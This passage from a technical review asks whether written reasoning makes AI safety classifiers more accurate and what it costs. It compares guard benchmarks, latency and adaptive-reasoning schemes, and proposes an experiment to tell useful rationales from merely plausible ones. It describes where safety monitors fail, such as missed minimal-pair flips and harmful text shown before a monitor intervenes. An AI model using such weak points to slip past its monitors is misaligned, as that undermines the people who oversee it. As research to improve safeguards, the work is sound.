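Welch and colleagues tested a related method that measures confidence by the share of ten sampled answers that agree. They scored how well each confidence measure ranked right answers above wrong ones. On visual math problems, agreement with reasoning scored 0.684, compared with 0.219 for the answer's probability with reasoning and 0.432 for the answer's probability without reasoning. On a task of naming cat and dog breeds, however, agreement with reasoning scored only 0.264, while the answer's probability without reasoning scored 0.710.

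Ordinary moderation is probably more like naming a breed than solving a math problem, which suggests averaging would help guards less than the formula alone implies. Neither study used safety data or measured recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so it is unknown how much of the gap averaging would close for a guard.

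## On which safety tasks does reasoning earn its cost?

Reasoning has helped safety classifiers most when a written policy overrides what they learned in training, and on the minority of items where models disagree about whether a rule applies. Even in these cases, a newer classifier has gained less from reasoning than the early results suggested. On ordinary moderation, a classifier that answers without reasoning first does about as well and costs much less to run.

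### Policies that contradict the training

Sreedhar and colleagues tested their Llama guards on two sets of custom policies. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, bans on financial and tax advice, and protection against prompt injection, in which someone plants new instructions for the model in a text. CoSA has five scenarios in which the usual rules may not apply. For example, a game might allow slurs, and a film studio or a public prosecutor might need graphic descriptions.

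The reasoning guard scored 88.2 F1 on CoSA, compared with 81.8 for a guard trained on labels alone. On DynaGuardrail, the difference was much smaller, at 87.6 to 87.1. Over four runs of the reasoning guard on the same prompts, the standard deviation was 2.0 points on CoSA and 0.6 on DynaGuardrail, so the CoSA gain is about three times the standard deviation and the DynaGuardrail gain is less than one. There may be no gain on DynaGuardrail at all, because the label-only guard's scores in the four domains average 88.5, not the 87.1 that the paper prints. That would put it almost a point ahead of the reasoning guard.

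These spreads don't include variation from retraining the guard. However, two more reasoning guards, trained on random samples of 5,000 and 500 examples, scored 86.2 and 86.0 on CoSA, so the gain probably isn't due to chance in one training run. The test set looks small. An F1 of 97.3 recurs in the language-learning scenario, and a guard would get that score if it caught 18 harmful prompts and made one mistake. If the score comes from those counts, a single verdict can change a scenario's score by almost three points.

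Sreedhar and colleagues think reasoning helped less on DynaGuardrail because its policies overlap with the harm categories in the training data. That fits the general safety policy, but the training categories include no ban on tax or financial advice. A better explanation may be that a new ban is easy to apply, since the guard only has to recognize a request for tax advice. In the CoSA game scenario, the guard has to set aside something it learned from thousands of examples, and writing down what the policy permits could help it do so. The argument for reasoning about rules with exceptions is similar, because a later clause can reverse the obvious verdict.

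Other guards gained less. Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-4B, and Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, tested a newer guard built on the same Gemma model. The Nemotron guard can answer with or without reasoning, so its figures measure only the effect of writing reasons at run time, which accounted for a little over half of the dual-mode Llama guard's gain on custom policies. Each cell shows F1 without reasoning, then with it:

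| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSA, game | 72.0 → 86.5 | 72.2 → 73.3 | 72 → 83 |
| CoSA, public prosecutor | 73.3 → 78.8 | 70.6 → 76.9 | 73 → 76 |
| CoSA, book publisher | 85.0 → 94.7 | 84.2 → 85.5 | 81 → 82 |
| CoSA, language learning | 97.9 → 97.3 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| CoSA, film | 80.8 → 83.9 | 81.8 → 82.7 | 86 → 73 |
| CoSA, average | 81.8 → 88.2 | 81.8 → 83.7 | 82.4 → 82.8 |
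| DynaGuardrail, average | 87.1 → 87.6 | 84.4 → 83.0 | 87.8 → 87.0 |

Reasoning raises Nemotron 3.5's score by 11 points on the game policy and lowers it by 13 on the film policy, so the two changes nearly cancel out. Both policies relax the usual rules, so a conflict between policy and training can't fully explain when reasoning helps. Gemma's average on DynaGuardrail fell mainly because its score on the tax policy dropped from 87.4 to 74.5. Singh and colleagues present reasoning as an aid to inspection, not as the more accurate mode.

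Different training data can help as much as reasoning does. Sreedhar and colleagues raised a reasoning guard's CoSA score from 86.2 to 90.9 by adding 1,080 training dialogues in which a chatbot has to keep to topics set by its operator. They didn't train a label-only guard on the same dialogues, so some of the advantage they found for reasoning might disappear if a label-only guard were also trained to follow many different rules.

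### Most of the gain is on hard cases

*AdaGuard*, from the bank Capital One, offers better evidence that reasoning helps with particular cases. Its guard receives a list of policies and gives a separate verdict on each. The team had three models judge each pair of input and policy, and used how often they agreed to estimate how hard the pair was.

On easy pairs, F1 was about the same with and without reasoning. On hard pairs, reasoning added 7 to 9 F1 points for Gemma4-E4B, both before any guard training and after fine-tuning. For a fully trained guard based on Nemotron Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised F1 on hard pairs from 21.8 to 44.9.

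Hard pairs made up about 15% of the training data. If the test data are similar, a gain of 8 points on hard pairs would add a little over one point overall. The team measured a similar overall gain on its test of new policies, where reasoning raised the Gemma guard's score from 86.6 to 88.2. An operator with a larger share of hard cases in its traffic would gain more.

One reason for caution is that models wrote the policies, the correct verdicts and the reasoning that accompanied those verdicts. On a hard pair, a guard that reasons may reach the correct verdict partly because its reasoning resembles that of the model that wrote the verdict. People checked the quality of the verdicts, but policies and traffic from a real product would be a stronger test.

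### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

Many developers know the idea of reasoning from a policy through gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model judges a text under several policies at once and gets credit only if every label is right:

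| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, its base model | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, its base model | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| Safety Reasoner, internal | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

All-or-nothing scoring makes small differences in per-label accuracy look large. Suppose each text came with ten policies and the model's mistakes were independent. An accuracy of 46.3% would mean getting 92.6% of the individual labels right, and 32.5% would mean 89.4%, a gap of about three points. The gains on the two public test sets are about that size.

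The base models also reason, so the comparison measures the effect of training them further to label content under a policy, not the effect of reasoning.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still beat its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. A complex risk is not necessarily new, and if a company has plenty of labeled examples, a classifier can learn the distinctions from them. OpenAI recommends reasoning when a harm is still developing, examples are scarce, or a delay is acceptable. Part of the advantage in such cases comes from reading the policy at run time, which guards that output only a label, such as Llama Guard, can also do.

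The operator can set gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI published scores at each level for a multilingual exam, on which more effort helped, but its classification scores don't distinguish between levels. The Capital One team ran that test on the 20-billion-parameter version:

| Reasoning effort | F1, all tests | F1, new policies | Tokens written | Seconds per item |
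|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.5 | 86.7 | 199 | 8.1 |
| Medium | 90.0 | 86.6 | 570 | 22.1 |
| High | 82.0 | 77.7 | 1,600 | 63.0 |

Going from low to medium effort nearly tripled the time without improving results. The drop at high effort is suspiciously large. The model may, for instance, have reached a length limit before giving its verdict, in which case the figure would be a poor measure of its judgment. Even the lowest setting includes about 200 tokens of output, so the test shows that extra reasoning didn't help, but not that the model would do as well with none. The same team tested DynaGuard-8B, another guard for custom policies, which scored 79.6 on the new policies without reasoning and 79.4 with it.

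### Images with text

Detecting harm that arises only from an image and its caption together sounds like a task for written reasoning. Saha and colleagues tested seven models without further training on MuPHI, their set of such items, and on Facebook Hateful Memes. They compared three prompts. The plain prompt asked for a label and a rationale, the second asked for step-by-step reasoning before the label, and the third had the model describe the image and the text separately before combining them. These are the macro-F1 scores, with the six open-weight models averaged:

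| Prompt | MuPHI, open models | MuPHI, GPT-5.5 | Hateful Memes, open models | Hateful Memes, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.4 | 81.1 | 54.5 | 71.7 |
| Chain of thought | 54.9 | 81.2 | 45.4 | 67.1 |
| Separate descriptions first | 70.9 | 77.7 | 56.7 | 68.3 |

On MuPHI, describing the parts first beat ordinary chain of thought by 16 points in the open models. On Hateful Memes, chain of thought lowered the scores of six of the seven models, including GPT-5.5. Describing the parts first helped three of the open models there and hurt the other three, compared with the plain prompt. Real memes often refer to old television shows or other popular culture, as Saha and colleagues point out, and reasoning can't supply a reference that the model doesn't know.

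The 16-point gain may have come mostly from the prompt making the open models less likely to call items harmful, rather than better at combining evidence. Saha and colleagues say that these models tended to call harmless items harmful, and that GPT-5.5 lost 3.4 points with the third prompt because it had no such tendency to correct. The models' rationales also suggest that describing the image and the text was not the main difficulty. With every prompt, at least 87.5% of the rationales described them adequately, but only 52% to 76% adequately explained why the combination was harmful.

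Pairs of items that differ only in the caption, one harmful and one not, provide a stricter test. On 457 such pairs from MuPHI, no model classified both items correctly in more than 35% of pairs, whichever prompt it was given. Even the plain prompt asks for a rationale, so the experiment compares ways of reasoning but doesn't measure how accurate the models are when they give only a label.

A checklist can replace open-ended reasoning. For *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts on guidelines for AI-generated pictures of blind people and people with dwarfism. For example, the guidelines rule out depicting adults with dwarfism as children or fantasy characters. Even with the guidelines in its prompt, GPT-5, a reasoning model, had an F1 of zero for both communities, meaning it correctly flagged almost nothing.

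The team then turned the guidelines into yes-or-no questions and marked an image unsafe if any answer was wrong. This raised GPT-4o's F1 on the dwarfism images from 19 to 78. On the images of blind people, the best checklist score was only 49, compared with 32 for random guessing. Marking an image unsafe for any wrong answer flags more images, which accounts for some of the improvement over models that flagged almost none. But as with MuPHI, telling the model exactly what to check helped more than letting it reason freely.

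### A vision guard that writes nothing

Na trained a label-only guard for images and text, ResponseGuard, on the same 123,093 examples as GuardReasoner-VL but without the rationales. ResponseGuard has 2 billion parameters and GuardReasoner-VL has 3 billion. These are their F1 scores, averaged across test sets by size:

| Task | ResponseGuard, no reasoning | GuardReasoner-VL, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
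| Harmful answers, all | 77.31 | 76.56 |
| Harmful prompts, all | 75.91 | 78.71 |
| Harmful prompts, text only | 77.76 | 78.74 |
| Harmful prompts, HarmImg images | 65.52 | 70.93 |
| Harmful prompts, SPA-VL images | 82.41 | 86.47 |

ResponseGuard scores slightly higher than the reasoning guard at classifying answers and 2.8 points lower at classifying prompts. The two guards start from different base models, so neither gap measures the effect of reasoning. ResponseGuard does show that a guard can classify answers this well without writing anything.

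Most of the gap on prompts comes from images. Na suspects that the cause is perception, since both guards' image encoders stayed frozen during training and the reasoning guard gives only about 6% of its attention to the image when it reaches its verdict. But a limitation that both guards share can't explain why one does better. GuardReasoner-VL might have a better encoder or benefit from its extra billion parameters, or its reasoning might help with images. Training the same vision model with and without reasoning would settle whether reasoning helps.

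### What the reasoning costs

Published estimates of the cost of reasoning range from about 1.3 times the cost of a direct answer to 150 times, mainly because they measure different things:

| Guards compared | Hardware | Seconds without reasoning | Seconds with reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sreedhar and colleagues, one sentence | 8 A100 GPUs, batched | 0.019 | 0.026 | 1.3 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues, full reasoning | 8 A100 GPUs, batched | 0.019 | 0.051 | 2.7 |
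| DynaGuard-8B | 4 A100 GPUs | 2.34 | 6.73 | 2.9 |
| AdaGuard, 4B | 4 A100 GPUs | 2.64 | 11.55 | 4.4 |
| ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL | 1 RTX A6000 GPU | 0.068 | 10.12 | 150 |

Sreedhar and colleagues' full rationales run to about 300 tokens, so writing one in 0.051 seconds would require almost 6,000 tokens per second. DynaGuard, a model of the same size, wrote fewer than 25 tokens per second in the Capital One tests. The 0.051 seconds must therefore be an average over many items that the GPUs processed together. An operator can use it to estimate how much hardware is needed, but not how long a user will wait. At these rates, the eight GPUs would take 5.3 hours to process a million items without reasoning, 7.1 hours with one sentence of reasoning per item and 14.3 hours with full reasoning.

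Na's 150-fold figure is the ratio of waiting times for a single verdict between a larger guard that writes about 238 tokens and one that writes nothing. The label-only modes of DynaGuard and AdaGuard still write 58 and 116 tokens of formatted output, which is one reason their ratios are so much lower. Much of the saving therefore comes from writing no text, and an operator can get some of it just by shortening the output format.

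Na also gives a theoretical estimate of about 100-fold. If a guard writes *c* tokens and then a verdict, it runs the model *c* + 1 times, while a label-only guard runs it once. With about 100 tokens of reasoning, the cost ratio is then at least

*c* + 1 ≈ 100.

The formula assumes two models of equal size and counts every written token as a full pass over the whole text. Models actually store their earlier computations, so each new token takes less computation than that. For 238 tokens, the formula gives a ratio of at least 239, well above the 150 that Na measured.

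Waiting time matters most when a guard checks an answer as the chatbot writes it. Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence and stopped the answer once its score passed a threshold. This stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically after the first 7% of the text. A guard that needs ten seconds per verdict is too slow to do this. But at the same threshold, ResponseGuard interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which would make most chatbots unusable. An operator would need a much higher threshold and would catch fewer harmful answers.

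### Reasoning only when needed

Since reasoning helps on a minority of cases, an operator could avoid most of the extra computation by using it only on those cases. The simplest method is a switch that the operator controls. NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a guard with a fast mode for standard classification and a reasoning mode for complex or novel policies. The operator can choose a mode for each policy without predicting which messages will be hard. Nemotron 3.5 has the same switch, and reasoning helped it with the game policy but hurt it with the film policy, which suggests testing both modes on each policy first.

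*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested three guards with reasoning on and off: Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, Nemotron 3.5 and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1. Artificial Analysis worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes the two Nemotron guards, but says it conducted the analysis independently. Each guard judged the same 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and waiting time was measured separately, one request at a time. This is a sensible way to measure the delay reasoning adds on ordinary prompts. But the comparison included no custom policies or chatbot answers, so it can't test the use for which NVIDIA recommends the reasoning mode.

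The guard can also decide for itself. AdaGuard first labels each policy as easy or hard for the given input, and it writes reasoning only for the hard ones. To teach it this, the Capital One team sampled a second verdict without reasoning whenever the guard had chosen to reason, and compared the two:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning corrected a wrong verdict | +1.5 |
| Right either way, hard pair | +1.0 |
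| Right either way, easy pair | +0.8 |
| Wrong either way | −0.75 |
| Reasoning spoiled a right verdict | −1.25 |

A correct verdict without reasoning receives a reward of +1.0, so the guard receives slightly less when it reasons about easy cases. When the team left this comparison out of training, the guard was soon reasoning about every case.

The comparison also reports how often reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and how often it spoiled a right one, which few other studies do. Late in training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts for which the Gemma guard used it and spoiled about 17%. For the Nemotron Nano guard, the figures were 20% and 18%. Some of these changes must be chance, since if the verdicts before and after reasoning were both coin flips, 25% would be corrected and another 25% spoiled. Chance affects both figures equally, so the net gains of 6 and 2 points are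 more informative, and they are small for cases that the guard had selected as hard.

Letting the Gemma guard choose worked about as well as making it always reason:

| AdaGuard mode | F1, all tests | F1, new policies | Tokens written | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 89.3 | 86.6 | 116 | 2.6 |
| Chooses when to reason | 90.3 | 88.2 | 669 | 7.5 |
| Always reasons | 89.7 | 88.2 | 1,069 | 11.6 |

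The guard that chooses whether to reason takes about a third less time than one that always reasons. It still takes almost three times as long as the guard that never reasons, and its F1 is one point higher. The gain was 1.6 points on new policies and about 1 point on the standard test sets, so it wasn't limited to unfamiliar rules. *LPG* (2026) shortens reasoning in another way. Its guard analyzes the user's intent, then considers only the rules that seem relevant.

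A third arrangement uses two models. At OpenAI, a small classifier selects content for Safety Reasoner to review. Even with that filter, OpenAI says safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner while the user already sees the answer, and intervenes if it detects a problem. This avoids the wait, but the user may see some harmful text before OpenAI intervenes.

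A two-stage system works only if the first guard's confidence predicts its errors. ResponseGuard's error rate is 17.2% over all cases but 5.5% on the half where it is most confident, so the other half contains about 84% of its mistakes. Sending only that half to a reasoning guard would give it a chance to correct most of the mistakes, with about half the compute needed to run it on every case.

Na did not test whether a reasoning guard would get those cases right. By the same arithmetic, ResponseGuard is wrong on about 29% of them, so the second guard would need more than 71% accuracy on the hardest half of the data to improve the verdicts. It would also never receive the cases that the first guard gets wrong with confidence.

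## What experiment would tell a useful rationale from a plausible one?

Researchers could tell useful rationales from merely plausible ones by training one guard on several altered versions of its rationales. Some versions would stay convincing but leave out the content that decides the verdict, while another would keep that content but be badly written. If the guard's accuracy depends on that content, the rationales are useful. Nobody appears to have run this whole study on a safety classifier, though several groups have run parts of it.

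### Seven versions of one guard

The study needs one base model, one set of labeled items and one set of rationales. According to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), the teacher models that write guards' rationales sometimes see the correct label before they write. In this study the teacher should not see the label, and experts should write the rationales for items the teacher gets wrong, so that the hard items stay in the data. No rationale may state the verdict, which always comes after the rationale in a fixed place.

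The table shows the seven versions, using the message from the man locked out of his house after a judge told him to stay away.

| Version | What the guard writes before "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Label only | Nothing |
| Reasoning on | "He wants to pick a lock, so the ban applies. It is his own house, which would exempt him. But a judge has told him to stay away, so the exemption fails." |
| Reasoning off (same weights) | Nothing |
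| Swapped | "She wants to open a neighbor's shed without the key. The shed isn't her home, so no exemption covers it." |
| Filler | A row of dots of the same length |
| Decisive step removed | "He wants to pick a lock, so the ban applies. It is his own house, which would exempt him. Requests about locks call for care, since people ask for many reasons." |
| Clumsy | "lock pick no key = ban on. house is of him so exempt maybe. judge say stay away, exempt is off, ban on again." |

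These seven versions need six training recipes, because "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" share their weights. Every guard that writes text should be trained both with and without that text, as Sreedhar and colleagues' dual-mode guards were, so that none is tested without a step that was always present in training. Each recipe also gets the same number of attempts to find a good learning rate and training length. Otherwise a badly trained label-only guard could make reasoning look useful, which probably happened in Liu and colleagues' work. Each guard's threshold is set on separate validation items so that all guards flag the same share of harmless items.

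Swapping gives an item the rationale of another item with the same label. The rationale keeps its style and length but has nothing to do with the prompt, so a guard trained this way can choose what to write only by first guessing the label, which makes its reasoning post-hoc by design. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on swapped solutions to grade-school math problems, and in one version swapped only between problems with the same number of operations. A safety study could similarly swap only between items that fall under the same policy clause.

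Models trained on swapped reasoning can outperform those trained on matching reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a model trained to plan routes through mazes with the worked steps from other mazes produced correct plans 95.4% of the time on one type of maze, compared with 62.1% for a model trained with matching steps. If a safety classifier showed the same pattern, its gain in accuracy couldn't come from reasoning about the prompt.

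The study should include at least two kinds of filler, because filler is not a fully neutral control. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave a large Qwen3 model 17 types of filler and found that the benefit depended on the type and the task. Some types changed the model's behavior as well as giving it more computation. Newer models also benefit more from filler than older ones did. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a test in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

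Prompting a trained guard to write less would take less compute than training new ones, but it would also change what the guard writes. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) makes this objection to experiments that vary length through the prompt. Researchers could also edit a trained guard's text at run time, but Cox and colleagues' results suggest that this would partly measure how easily unfamiliar text can override the guard.

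### Which results would support which conclusion

In this table, + means more accurate than the label-only guard and 0 means about as accurate.

| Version | Useful reasoning | Training effect only | Extra computation only | Plausibility only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | + | + | + | 0 |
| Reasoning off | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0 or + | + | 0 |
| Filler | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| Decisive step removed | 0 | 0 or + | + | 0 |
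| Clumsy | + | + | + | 0 |

The last column also requires ratings showing that people find the reasoning convincing. The altered versions need ratings too, to check that the alterations worked as intended. Raters should find the text without the decisive step nearly as convincing as the original, and the clumsy text much less convincing.

If the whole gain comes from training, comparing swapped rationales with matching ones helps explain why. If training on swapped rationales helps the guard as much, the gain probably comes from a general effect, such as less overfitting to the labels. If only matching rationales help, the guard has learned something from their content.

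Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose the label-only guard gets 85% of verdicts right, the filler guard 85.5%, and the dual-mode guard 86.5% with reasoning off and 88% with it on. Training on rationales then accounts for 1.5 points of the 3-point gain, and writing them accounts for the other 1.5. Extra computation could explain perhaps half a point of the gain from writing. The accuracy of the guard without the decisive step would show how much of the remaining point depends on reasoning through the case.

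A reasonable standard for a zero in the table is that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within one point of zero. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small study will produce that result for almost any two guards.

### How many items and training runs

Each guard judges the same items, so only the items on which exactly one of two guards is right can show which is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for such comparisons, uses only those items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of items the test needs. Let *d* be the share of items on which exactly one guard is right and *g* the difference in accuracy. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

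*N* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*².

If reasoning corrects 3% of verdicts and spoils 2%, then *d* is 0.05 and *g* is 0.01. This gives

*N* = 7.85 × 0.0499 / 0.0001 ≈ 3,900 items.

About 118 of those verdicts would be corrections and 78 would be new mistakes. The number of items rises quickly if the guards disagree more often or the difference is smaller:

| Share of verdicts that differ | 2-point gain | 1-point gain | 0.5-point gain |
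|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 3,900 | 15,700 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 7,800 | 31,400 |
| 15% | 2,900 | 11,800 | 47,100 |

Five percent may be too low. It is close to Na's resampling rate, which is more of a minimum, and Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned guard changed at least 10% of its verdicts on several test sets.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the formula in reverse to find the smallest gain a given test can reliably detect, approximately 2.8 × √(*d*/*N*). If 5% of verdicts differ, that gain is 1.5 points on WildGuardTest's 1,725 items and 3 points on XSTest's 446 answers, so neither set alone is large enough to reliably detect a one-point gain from reasoning.

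Some common calculators return the sample size per group for two independent groups. Kotawala warns that multiplying this figure by one minus the correlation between the two guards' results gives about half the required number of items. A study planned this way would test about 1,950 items and have only about a 50% chance of detecting a one-point gain.

Three other things increase the number of items needed. Comparing "reasoning on" with all six other versions requires a stricter significance level, and dividing 5% by six raises the number from 3,900 to about 6,000. Many safety prompts are variants of the same jailbreak template, and 100 such variants contain less information than 100 unrelated prompts. Drawing separate conclusions about ordinary prompts and multi-step policies requires a full sample for each group.

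More items can't make up for training each guard only once, because two runs of the same recipe give different guards. In Na's comparison, the standard deviation of F1 between runs was at most 0.4 points. If accuracy varies by 0.4 points too, five runs per version add a standard error of

0.4 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.25 points

to the 0.36 points from 3,900 items. The combined standard error is 0.44 points, and the chance of detecting a real one-point gain falls to about 63%. With 8,000 items and ten runs per version, it is about 90%. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, since averaging each item over several runs also removes some noise between items. Ten runs of six recipes would mean training 60 guards, which is affordable at 1 billion parameters but expensive at 8 billion.

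### Rationales that give away the answer

Scoring the rationales directly would take less work than training 60 guards, but label leakage can inflate the usual score. To compute that score, researchers train a second model, the evaluator, and measure how much better it predicts the label when it can read the rationale. A rationale that only restates the label, such as "This is unsafe because it is unsafe," lets the evaluator predict the label perfectly but explains nothing.

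Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, handle this by splitting the rationales into two groups. A rationale counts as leaking if the evaluator can predict the model's answer from the rationale alone, without the question. In each group, they calculate the gain *G*, which is the evaluator's accuracy with the question and rationale minus its accuracy with the question alone. The score, called LAS, gives the groups equal weight:

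LAS = ½ (*G*(leaking) + *G*(not leaking)).

Suppose 80 of a guard's 100 rationales leak. The evaluator predicts the guard's verdict correctly in 60 of these 80 cases from the prompt alone and in all 80 with the rationale, a gain of 25 percentage points. In the other 20 cases, it is right 12 times without the rationale and 11 times with it, a loss of 5 points. The average gain across all 100 cases is 19 points, but LAS is only 10 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

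LAS is poorly suited to guards because a guard usually has only two verdicts. An evaluator that guesses will be right about half the time, which means many uninformative rationales will count as leaking by chance. Good rationales also nearly always indicate a verdict, and LAS is undefined if every rationale leaks. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

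*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) instead compares each rationale with an empty one that only combines the question and the answer. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." REV measures how much the probability the evaluator assigns to the answer rises when the real rationale is added to the empty one, so a rationale gets credit only for new information, such as the fact that cold slows spoilage. But the empty rationale already contains the answer, so the real one may have almost nothing to add.

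*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove the leak itself. A small model finds the words that give away the label, and another model rewrites those words to fit each possible label. The evaluator then trains on all the rewritten versions, with a penalty for relying on whatever changes between them. The RORA score is the evaluator's average log-probability for the right label with the rationale, minus that of a model that sees only the question.

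Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The scales differ, so scores are comparable only within a column:

| Rationale | No correction | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts plus the answer | 0.673 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer combined | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
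| The answer alone | 0.673 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA gives similar scores to the two rationales that contain relevant facts and ranks both well above the others. The uncorrected score of 0.673 is almost ln 2 (0.693), the most information that the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question can provide.

RORA may still have trouble with moderation, where the decisive step is often one inference away from the verdict. In the lock case, "the exemption fails" reveals the label, but it is also the conclusion the rationale had to reach. A method that discards words that reveal the label might discard that step too.

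Harmless items need separate scores. In Carton and colleagues' data on personal attacks, annotators had nothing to highlight in the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." The empty rationale still scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency, because the model predicts "no attack" when given no text. If a guard defaults to "safe", its rationales for safe verdicts would score high for the same reason.

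These measures test what another model can do with a rationale, so none of them shows that the rationale improved the guard's verdict. ThinkGuard, for example, writes its critiques after its verdicts, so the critiques could score well on all three measures without having affected any verdict. Chen and colleagues note that REV doesn't replace accuracy and can be positive even for a rationale that supports a wrong answer. The measures are better suited to checking the altered rationales. For instance, removing the decisive step should lower a rationale's RORA score, and swapped rationales should reveal the label about as well as the originals do.

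### Do the rationales that experts like correct more verdicts?

The same study can test whether ratings predict usefulness. Experts read the item, the policy and a rationale, without being told whether the guard's verdict was right, and rate how convincing the rationale is. The gain on that item is +1 if reasoning corrected the verdict, −1 if it spoiled it and 0 if it made no difference. The analysis then estimates

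gain = α + β × rating + γ × difficulty,

where β shows whether better-rated rationales go with larger gains on equally difficult items.

Leaving out difficulty could reverse the result. Here is an invented example with 1,000 items:

| Items | Rating | Number | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | High | 700 | 99% | 99% |
| Easy | Low | 100 | 99% | 99% |
| Hard | High | 50 | 50% | 70% |
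| Hard | Low | 150 | 50% | 60% |

Among hard items, high-rated rationales raise accuracy twice as much as low-rated ones. Overall, however, accuracy rises by only 1.3 points on items with high-rated rationales, compared with 6 points on items with low-rated ones, because most high-rated rationales are about easy items, which leave no room for improvement.

The share of label-only guards that get an item wrong is a convenient measure of its difficulty. Their random mistakes don't affect the gain from reasoning, which is measured by comparing the dual-mode guard with reasoning on and off. If both figures came from the same run, an item that the guard got wrong by bad luck would look difficult and would also seem to improve with reasoning.

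Hase and colleagues came closest to doing this analysis. They collected 902 crowdworker ratings of explanations, on a scale of 1 to 5, and compared them with whether each explanation helped the evaluator predict the model's answer. For common-sense questions where the explanation gave away the answer, ratings averaged 2.58 when the explanation corrected the evaluator's prediction and 2.65 when it didn't change the prediction. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Experts who rate a guard's rationales should therefore see them with any sentence that states the verdict removed.

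Even a clearly positive β wouldn't prove that convincing rationales cause better verdicts. A right verdict is easier to argue for convincingly, so correcting a verdict can raise its rationale's rating. The altered versions avoid this problem because the researchers decide what each guard learns to write. If the clumsy guard is as accurate as the fluent one, fluency didn't produce the gain, regardless of the ratings.

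The test labels need checking too, by people who haven't read the rationales. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' judgments on a subjective labeling task shifted toward a language model's suggestions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labeling what texts reveal about their writers, guards against this by showing annotators the model's output only after they have made an initial judgment. For a safety study, the simplest approach would be not to show annotators the output at all.

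This check can be fairly small, because the difference in accuracy between two guards depends only on the items where their verdicts differ. Where they agree, correcting a label changes both scores equally. With 3,900 items and 5% disagreement, that leaves about 195 items per comparison. Three experts could relabel them, mixed with an equal number of other items so that the experts can't tell which are disputed. Comparing F1 scores would require checking more labels, because the difference in F1 also depends on the items where the guards agree.

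### Pairs in which one fact flips the label

The two items in a minimal pair differ in a single fact, which reverses the right verdict. A guard that reacts only to words such as "pick" therefore gets one of the two wrong. In the lock message, the man writes that his wife changed the locks "after the judge told me to stay away". If he had written "after the judge told me I could stay", the own-home exception would apply and the right verdict would be "safe".

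*HaloGuard 1.0* uses such pairs in training, matching each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent. Saha and colleagues use pairs for testing and measure two rates. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which a model's verdict changes, and the correct-flip rate is the share in which it gets both items right. The best correct-flip rate was 35% on the MuPHI pairs. On 1,050 pairs from Facebook Hateful Memes, where the image changes instead of the caption, it was 25%, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each item.

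The same models' macro-F1 scores look much better. The best open model reached 75.6 on MuPHI and 64.7 on Hateful Memes, and GPT-5.5 did better on both. Part of the gap must come from using different items. A model that gets both items right in at most 35% of pairs can't exceed 67.5% accuracy on those pairs, and macro-F1 can't exceed accuracy when half the items are harmful, so the 75.6 can't come from the same pairs. The low flip rates still show that the models often missed the one change that mattered, but a fair comparison would calculate both measures on the same items.

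A low correct-flip rate can also result from a bad threshold. A model that labels everything harmful never flips, even if it always gives the harmful item in a pair a higher score. Researchers should therefore also report how often the harmful item gets the higher score.

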